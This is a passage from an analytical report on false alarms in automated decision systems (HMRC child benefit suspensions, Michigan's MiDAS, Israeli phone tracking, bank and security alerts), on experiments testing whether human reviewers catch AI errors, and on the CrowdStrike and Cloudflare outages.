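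The courts became stricter over the same period. In April 2020 the High Court ordered Shin Bet to stop tracking phones unless parliament began to legislate (Altman, 2020, *High Court says gov't must legislate COVID-19 phone-tracking*). Parliament passed a law that July. *The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's mission in Geneva, reports that on 1 March 2021 six of the seven judges left the law in place but ended its sweeping use. The government had until 14 March to write clear rules. After that it could use the tracking mainly for patients who refused to cooperate or could not remember their contacts, according to ACRI (2021), the civil rights association that brought the case. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the court thought human tracers were more effective and feared that the surveillance could become permanent.

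The Comptroller had already found four incidents in which Shin Bet broke rules or procedures in ways that could affect privacy, although the agency kept the data on separate servers and deleted them, at first after 7 days and later after 14. A higher yield would not have prevented these incidents.

### Child benefit and travel records

HMRC, the UK tax authority, used travel records to look for parents who had moved abroad and were still claiming child benefit. The Home Office compared claims with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC suspended their payments at once and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. The data recorded intended journeys, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. A parent who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin could appear never to have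 returned.

HMRC says that staff, not software, decided to open each enquiry and suspend each payment. The table shows how the cases had ended by April 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

| Outcome | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Otherwise found eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
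| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 |
| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |

In the pilot, HMRC checked its payroll records for signs that a parent was still working in the UK before it opened an enquiry. The pilot's 61% success rate therefore covers only the 3,656 cases left after this check, of which 2,245 were successful. HMRC dropped the check at the start of the rollout and suspended payments to all 23,794 families. By April 2026, 38% of those families had proved ineligible.

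Published counts of families whose child benefit HMRC wrongly suspended range from about 3,600 to 17,000. The lowest count, about 15% of cases, dates from the end of October 2025, when HMRC had only begun to clear people (BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*). In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had resumed 17,048 payments (PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle*, 2026), and "71% wrongly stopped" became the usual figure. HMRC then found that its records included cases it had screened but never opened (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*, 2026), and in March it reduced the count to 13,700.

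The figure of "over 8000" in the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* appears to leave out the 5,327 families cleared by the payroll check, who had also lost their payments. A letter from HMRC's chief executive to the Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026) gives the newest figures. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had found about 14,400 families eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. About 61% of the suspensions were therefore wrong, a precision of 39%.

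The measured error rate also depends heavily on when the cases are counted. In the monthly table that Marks supplied, 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible, which implies an error rate of 92%. By February, the ineligible share had risen to 41%. The share was lower in December because eligible parents could clear themselves with a phone call, while HMRC took longer to confirm that others were ineligible.

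The label "ineligible" is imperfect because HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply. *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, published by The Detail, reports that about 14% of the pilot's ineligible findings were later overturned on appeal. If 2,245 findings remained after appeals, HMRC originally made about 2,610, or 71% of its enquiries instead of 61%. HMRC's estimate of the pilot's savings also fell, from £17 million in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) to about £15 million in the National Audit Office's account.

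### Whether the missing payroll check explains the errors

MPs blamed the removal of the payroll check, and the Treasury Committee's chair called it a "costly error". But in the pilot, the check had removed only 12% of the matches that the Home Office sent. If HMRC had opened enquiries into those cases too, 2,245 of 4,183 (54%) would have been ineligible. On the pilot's figures, dropping the check should have lowered the success rate from 61% to 54%, but it fell to 38%.

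We can also estimate the missing check's effect from the rollout, by excluding the 5,327 cases that the check later cleared. Of the remaining 18,467 cases, 9,010 (49%) were ineligible, which is still 12 percentage points below the pilot. The missing check therefore explains between a third and a half of the fall, depending on which set of cases we use. This range is approximate because the rollout's check was simpler and favoured claimants, and because, as a minister told Parliament in January 2026, HMRC could not fully separate payroll clearances from cases in which parents had supplied evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026)).

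The problems in Northern Ireland received much attention but account for little of the overall error rate. Of the 826 families affected there, 744 (90%) were eligible, but leaving out all 826 would raise the ineligible share for the whole rollout by only about one percentage point. For trips to most European countries, HMRC also sent people a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. The form was a serious burden, but it should have made the system's success rate look higher, because eligible parents who gave up would have counted as ineligible.

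Two other changes are more likely causes. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout began. The longer period probably caught more families who had been away and come back, and it increased the risk of flagging parents for absences before their child was born. The second change was HMRC's decision to let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and HMRC attributes the lower success rate to this. If HMRC is right, some ineligible parents may have kept their payments, and the true share of wrong suspensions would be lower than 61%. The published data do not show how much each change contributed.

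The pilot's payroll check stopped 527 of 1,938 wrong suspensions, so its q in the break-even condition was about 0.27. HMRC dropped the check because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available and it thought the check too complicated for temporary staff. People still approved each suspension in the rollout, but they lacked the information that would have let them catch many of the mistakes.

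HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million before costs, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The £60 million works out to more than £6,000 for each ineligible claim, or over four years of payments for one child, so the estimate must depend heavily on how long HMRC thinks the wrong payments would have continued.

Very little of this money depended on suspending payments immediately. At £27.05 a week for one child, a month's notice would have cost about £117 per ineligible claim, or £1.1 million for 9,300 claims. If notice had let every eligible family keep its payments, it would have been worthwhile as long as a wrong suspension did more than about £75 of harm. HMRC backdated the payments, but losing several weeks' income and having to collect bank statements and medical letters could easily do that much harm.

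An early sign of trouble came in the week of 29 September, when the number of phone calls equalled 13% of active enquiries, up from 4% two weeks before. HMRC nevertheless opened almost 14,000 enquiries, more than half the total, in the three weeks from 6 October. It was monitoring how many ineligible claims it found but had no targets for how claimants were treated. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise.

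Within two to four weeks of recognising the problem in mid-October, HMRC restored a payroll check, reinstated 5,327 payments automatically, apologised and gave parents more time to reply. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. The small total is weak evidence that little harm was done, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress.

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it looked at payroll records first and gave parents a month to respond before suspending payments. It also added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible. That share may rise, because HMRC has opened almost 4,100 enquiries and ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout.

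### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to issue fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The system treated data discrepancies as evidence of illegal conduct and could find a person guilty by default. The agency then seized tax refunds, took money from wages and charged penalties of 400% of the amount owed, according to *Technology and Public Law*.

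Discrepancies often arose because MiDAS spread earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who had worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits could appear to have done both at once. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a similar way.

*Technology and Public Law* reports that MiDAS had a 93% error rate but does not say what the 93% is a share of. The figure comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement. The agency concluded that 20,965 of them were not fraud. The error rate therefore applies to those findings, not to all unemployment claims. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake by them or the agency.

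The agency later reviewed more cases. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings with some human involvement. Those rates imply about 44,000 wrong findings, which fits the usual statement that Michigan falsely accused more than 40,000 people. Nearly a quarter of the wrong findings had involved a human.

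The gap between 85% and 44% does not prove that people corrected half of the machine's mistakes, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. The cases that staff handled may have had stronger evidence from the start. Even with staff involved, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong, which makes them a very poor basis for a 400% penalty.

In a 2017 settlement, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review, to reverse certain findings and to refund the money collected under them. In July 2022, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue state agencies for money for violating their constitutional rights. The state settled that class action for $20 million in January 2023, more than seven years after the agency made the findings.

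### Money-laundering and security alerts

Vendors and consultants often say that 90% or 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, provides a public count that supports such figures. The banks in its survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports with the authorities. That is one report for every 25 alerts, or a false alarm rate of about 96% if every alert that didn't lead to a report is counted as false.

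This calculation counts an alert as right if it led to a report and wrong if an analyst dismissed it. But a report records only a suspicion, and an analyst may dismiss an alert about a real launderer. One report can also combine several alerts, so the share of alerts that contributed to a report was probably above 4%. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, but investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

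The survey is also nine years old, so it is a poor guide to banks that have since adopted machine learning. Most of these alerts only sent a case to an analyst, unlike Thailand's freezes of suspected mule accounts in 2025, which cut innocent customers off from their money.

The most dramatic false-positive figure for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, comes from the title of *99% False Positives* (2022), by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic. They surveyed and interviewed a few dozen practitioners about their experience and did not count alerts. A 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts by Vectra AI, which sells detection software, gave a figure of 83%, also based on the analysts' own estimates.

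*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Limin Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one security operations centre collected over four years. The centre knew of only 11 successful attacks in that time. One attack can set off many alerts, so 11 divided by 115 million is not the alerts' precision, but the great majority of alerts clearly had nothing to do with a successful attack.

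Many of these alerts were not mistakes either. Some recorded real attempts that failed, and others were "benign triggers", in which software correctly detected unusual behaviour that turned out to be legitimate. An alert that someone is guessing passwords is correct even if every guess fails. It would justify blocking the guesser, but not disconnecting the server. Whether such an alert counts as a false positive therefore depends on the action that follows it.

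The table lists the main counts, which are not comparable with one another because each has a different denominator or definition of error.

| System | Action | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin Bet phone tracking, to August 2020 | Compulsory quarantine | Listed contacts who tested positive | 3.5% of 499,577 |
| All Israeli contact tracing, July–August 2020 | Compulsory quarantine | Objections that call centres accepted | About 62% |
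| HMRC pilot, 2024 | Suspension of child benefit | Enquiries that found the family ineligible | 61% of 3,656 |
| HMRC rollout, 2025 | Suspension of child benefit | Closed enquiries that found the family ineligible | 39% of about 23,700 |
| MiDAS without human involvement, first review | Fraud finding and penalty | Findings that were not fraud | 93% of 22,427 |
| MiDAS without human involvement, later review | Fraud finding and penalty | Findings that were not fraud | 85% of 40,195 |
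| MiDAS with some human involvement | Fraud finding and penalty | Findings that were not fraud | 44% of 22,589 |
| Money-laundering alerts at US banks, 2017 | Review by an analyst | Reports filed per 100 alerts | About 4 |
| Network alerts at one security centre, over four years | Review by an analyst | Known successful attacks in the period | 11, against 115 million alerts |

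## Controlled experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

Michigan's records do not show how many of the machine's mistakes staff corrected. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers, plant errors in a machine's output and randomly choose who sees it. They can then estimate the two quantities in the break-even condition: q, the share of false alarms that a reviewer stops, and m, the share of true alarms that a reviewer dismisses.

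### How review goes wrong

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice from the machine, for example by approving a freeze on an innocent account. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Errors of commission lower q, but errors of omission affect neither q nor m because both cover only flagged cases. An organisation that checks only how its staff handle alarms will therefore miss errors of omission.

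The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgment. It raises m. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

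Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when people receive many alarms, most of them unimportant. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. They did not assign reminders at random, so some of the fall may be due to more complicated visits.

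Reviewers who are rushed or overloaded tend to choose whichever response takes the least effort. If approving an alarm takes one click and dismissing it takes a written explanation, they will probably approve too many, and they will dismiss too many if dismissing is easier. A long queue of alarms also leaves them no time to look for what the machine missed.

In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. But an employer that blames staff only for missed fraud gives them a reason to approve every freeze. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a system's failure. Blaming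 operators in this way does little for accuracy if they have no time or authority to intervene.

### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

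The doctors who received some wrong advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

Zwaan and colleagues object that any wrong information would have had the same effect. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. No group worked without advice either, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the lack of the correct advice the other group received.

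*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found even larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Trust can therefore badly mislead even experts, although few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

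### Advice from people and from machines

One way to test Zwaan's objection is to give people the same advice and change only its apparent source. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a randomly correct or incorrect recommendation, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

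People switched most often for the human when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when they described it as still in testing. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, since people did not consistently trust machines more than other people. But their objection is mainly to the name "automation bias". A faulty model can give the same wrong advice to every reviewer in an organisation, whereas a colleague's mistake may mislead a few.

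The predicted chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds, with less time and a more obscured aircraft, raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn's main measure counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so less switching does not necessarily mean better judgment.

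Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice and the public in 9%, but these percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%. The adjustment allowed for the cadets' better scores in practice rounds but not for the three years between the two surveys.

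The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets completed about 1,180 easier trials, and 44% of all trials came with AI advice, so about 519 of the easier ones should have included it. The researchers' total is 516, so they can hardly have left out the trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

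### Security analysts and reported emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the most relevant experiment for a pipeline. Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested the company's own AI agent, which sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. The trial randomised 167 professional analysts, each of whom judged 25 real emails and earned more for speed and accuracy. One group saw the agent's verdict and reasons for every email, and a control group saw neither. A third group received emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing it.

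The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each queue, one harmless email that the agent appeared to flag and one malicious email that it appeared to clear. The table shows the results converted to the share of emails that analysts called malicious.

| Type of email | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent flagged it | 88% | 82% |
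| Harmless, agent flagged it | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent cleared it | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, agent cleared it | 14% | 35% |

In the break-even condition, the analysts who saw the verdict stopped 46% of the false alarms (q = 0.46) and dismissed 12% of the true ones (m = 0.12). Bono concludes that they did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, because the gap between 54% and 48% was not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, and with just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points.

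The errors of omission are much clearer. Analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts had been warned that 5% of such verdicts were wrong, so general information about accuracy did not prevent these errors.

Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono argues that this reduces protection only slightly, because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. The results also support a less favourable reading. Suppose the agent flags 80% of malicious emails, as in Bono's pessimistic scenario. Analysts who see only the flagged emails catch 88% of the malicious ones among them, or 70% of all malicious emails. If they also read the rest, they catch 54% of what the agent missed, which raises the total to 81%. In a queue like the experiment's,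 however, they would have to read four unflagged emails for every flagged one, and they would wrongly flag 14% of the harmless emails among those extra ones.

Closing those emails does save a lot of work. Bono estimates that analysts with the agent found 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that about four-fifths of the gain came from leaving out the emails the agent had cleared.

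### Lenders, recruiters and benefits advisers

Reviewers are also supposed to notice when a system treats people unfairly. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

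The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They chose an applicant whom the AI clearly preferred only about 55% of the time, but even this weak influence changed the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the discriminatory AI favoured men, and those with the fair AI showed no gender gap.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion. Participants' pay complicates the comparison between the two AIs, because they earned more for choosing applicants who performed well, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A bank that wants its reviewers to stop discrimination therefore has to make doing so part of their job. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction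 on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on when to override the AI and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

People can trust a system too much and too little in the same session. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food benefits. A control group answered 49% correctly. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. When the chatbot was right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers answered 76% correctly, about 20 points lower than if they had copied every answer. Yet on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds.

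These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims, and 37% failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed in the main results because caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention at work.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent as the reviewer of fraud cases. The agent judged 39 of 60 cases correctly, while applying a threshold to the original fraud score got 43 right. The difference is small, but when the agent changed a right answer to a wrong one, it often wrote a coherent rationale. A manager who judged reviews by their written reasons could have mistaken these errors for careful work.

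### Whether adding a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gap was 0.27 on tasks that required a choice between fixed options.

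When people outperformed the AI, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

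This is a serious problem for human review as a safeguard, because AI now outperforms people on many more tasks than it did in 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors that fits the pattern. Doctors with a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without one, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

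However, most of these experiments measure average accuracy or quality, which can hide a difference in harm. A reviewer who dismisses several true alarms about small thefts but stops one salary from being wrongly frozen lowers accuracy, yet may still reduce harm. The person and the AI also usually saw the same information. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI, and they showed a small average gain that was not statistically significant.

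### What has improved review

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) followed up the Pakistani trial by testing a warning. It randomised 72 doctors with AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. The warning showed one group the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a percentage and a green, amber or red light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

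The rating for each case came from three other language models, so it was a second opinion as well as a warning. This check probably adds only seconds, but it will fail when all the models make the same mistake. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the coloured light together, but the light seems more likely to have produced the effect, because Bono's analysts had a general accuracy figure and still missed many wrongly cleared emails.

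Showing the AI's own confidence has a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence ratings nor explanations made a significant difference on average. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes testing better confidence signals for security alerts with 40 people, but reports only simulation results. The form of an explanation may matter more than its presence. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

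Explanations are most useful when the reviewer can check them quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that decide debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. It marks the exact passages in the filings that support each recommendation. In a controlled study with 66 law students, reviewers using the assistant were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. Few other aids have both saved time and reduced errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a similar division of work in a security operations centre, where an AI system gathers evidence from several systems and the analyst makes the decision.

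Another approach makes reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 online participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them least. Judging each case first also uses up most of the time the machine would have saved. *ContextBuddy* (2025) also warns that delaying advice can lead experienced security analysts to ignore it when it is right, so reviewers who catch more of the machine's errors may also reject more of its correct advice.

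Seeding means mixing cases with known answers into the queue. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags. Seeding addresses people's well-documented tendency to miss rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target and found that they missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Seeding makes targets less rare and gives reviewers feedback, which participants in the Commission's study said they lacked. Bono used planted errors to measure how analysts behaved but did not test whether seeding improves their performance.

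There is little direct evidence that giving reviewers more time helps them catch errors, because none of the main experiments here varied the time reviewers had for the same case. Worledge and colleagues do show how much staff time this might take. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case, and an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% should have failed and another 10% should have led to a smaller award. The research assistants who found these errors took 14 minutes per reading, though three of them read each case. Giving attorneys 14 minutes for each of 30,000 cases a year would take about 5,000 extra hours, or roughly three full-time staff.

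### From written cases to a full queue

An analyst in Bono's experiment spent about 50 seconds on each email and finished in a little over 20 minutes. At that pace, an eight-hour shift would cover about 570 emails. The experiment therefore reproduces the speed of a busy job reasonably well, but it was too short to reproduce the boredom or tiredness, or to measure how a reviewer's skill changes over a year.

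The mix of cases in the medical trials also differs from that in practice. A bank's analyst may see nine false alarms for every true one, and a reviewer who has learned to expect false alarms is more likely to dismiss a real alarm than to approve everything. The trials, in which at least half of the advice was right, are weak evidence of how that reviewer would behave. They more closely resemble work with a system that is nearly always right, but they may understate how often reviewers miss such a system's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with variable ones.

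Other features of experiments make people look more gullible than they are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers with no stake in the task, and that the bias was much weaker or absent among experts doing tasks close to their real job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised tests of AI diagnosis used written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* detected no sign that doctors had copied the AI's assessments into their notes.

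The best field evidence is fairly encouraging. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised 4,681 cases in a child protection service where an algorithm helped workers decide which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers did not follow the algorithm mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. But staff discretion does not always have the intended effect. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave employment caseworkers predictions meant to direct their effort towards people at risk of long unemployment, but the caseworkers changed their behaviour in a different way.

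Child protection workers can also draw on knowledge that the algorithm lacks. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* found that workers said they disagreed with risk scores because the algorithm lacked context, and that they were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. An analyst who has under two minutes per alert and sees only the data that triggered it is in a much weaker position to catch errors. Field results like these probably apply better to a bank's investigators, who can phone the customer, than to the analysts who first screen its alerts.

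An operator can test which experiment its own staff resemble by planting false alarms among their alerts. If ten analysts each handle 300 alerts a day and 2% of these are planted, the operator collects 60 results a day. After two days it would know q to within about ten percentage points, using around 2% of the analysts' time. Planting true alarms as well would measure m. The planted cases have to look real, and the software must not act on them. Comparing the first hour of a shift with the last would also show how much fatigue matters, which a 20-minute experiment is too short to measure.

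## Incident reports on automated actions that spread failure

Incident reports describe failures that nobody planned, while planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of in advance. In several of the best documented incidents, software spread the damage before a reviewer could have seen it. A good report establishes what changed, how the change reached other systems, when people noticed and how they stopped it. Engineers can sometimes confirm this causal chain by reproducing the fault.

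Incident reports cannot show how often such chains occur, because operators write them after failures and rarely publish how many similar actions went well. Cloudflare, a US company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, rebuilds a file for detecting bots every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year (Cloudflare, 2025). Even one disastrous file a year, a failure rate of about one in 100,000, could take much of the web offline. Operators also usually investigate their own failures and have a reason to present the cause as narrow and already fixed.

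### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a customer's computers for signs of attack and can block what it finds. The company often sends out new detection rules without changing the program itself, to respond quickly to new methods of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole computer. This part starts early when Windows boots so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early.

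CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when the company added a new type of rule. The definition of these rules listed 21 input fields, but the code that ran them supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, and one required a specific value in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

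Several checks had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. The tool that validated new rules was built on the assumption that the program would receive 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had stress-tested an earlier rule of the same type but did not stress-test the new ones before release. A second check helps most when it fails independently of the first, but these checks largely had the same gap in coverage.

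CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again at every start before they could download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after looking up an encryption key. If half of the 8.5 million computers each needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs took more than a million hours.

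CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of its usual Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage. Parametrix, a company that insures against such outages, estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

The company then corrected the number of fields, stopped the program from reading past the end of its inputs and began testing every new rule. It also introduced staged release, in which a change goes to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only after the company has watched for problems. Customers can now choose when and where they receive new rules. Staged release is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it can limit the damage from a fault that nobody foresaw. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have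 failed instead of 8.5 million.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began after engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC to improve security. A query that did not specify which part of the database to search then began returning duplicate rows. Cloudflare used this query to build its bot-detection file, a list of the traits that a machine-learning model uses to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. The duplicates pushed the list past a fixed limit of 200 traits, and the software that handles web traffic failed when it loaded the file.

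Cloudflare automatically sent each new version of the file to its whole network because bot operators change their methods quickly. The engineers were updating the database in stages, but this did not protect the network, because even a partly updated database could produce a bad file. The staged update also made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again.

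This looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time, and some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after visitors to customers' sites began seeing errors, but the engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37. They stopped the distribution of new files at 14:24 and restored most traffic at 14:30 with an older file. The last services recovered at 17:06.

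In a later post, Cloudflare (2025) said the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but its original timeline shows about three hours between the first errors and the main recovery. ThousandEyes, which sells network monitoring, provides some outside confirmation in *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025). It recorded failures from about 11:30 and found that servers were returning errors while connections to them still worked, but its account of the root cause relies on Cloudflare's own review.

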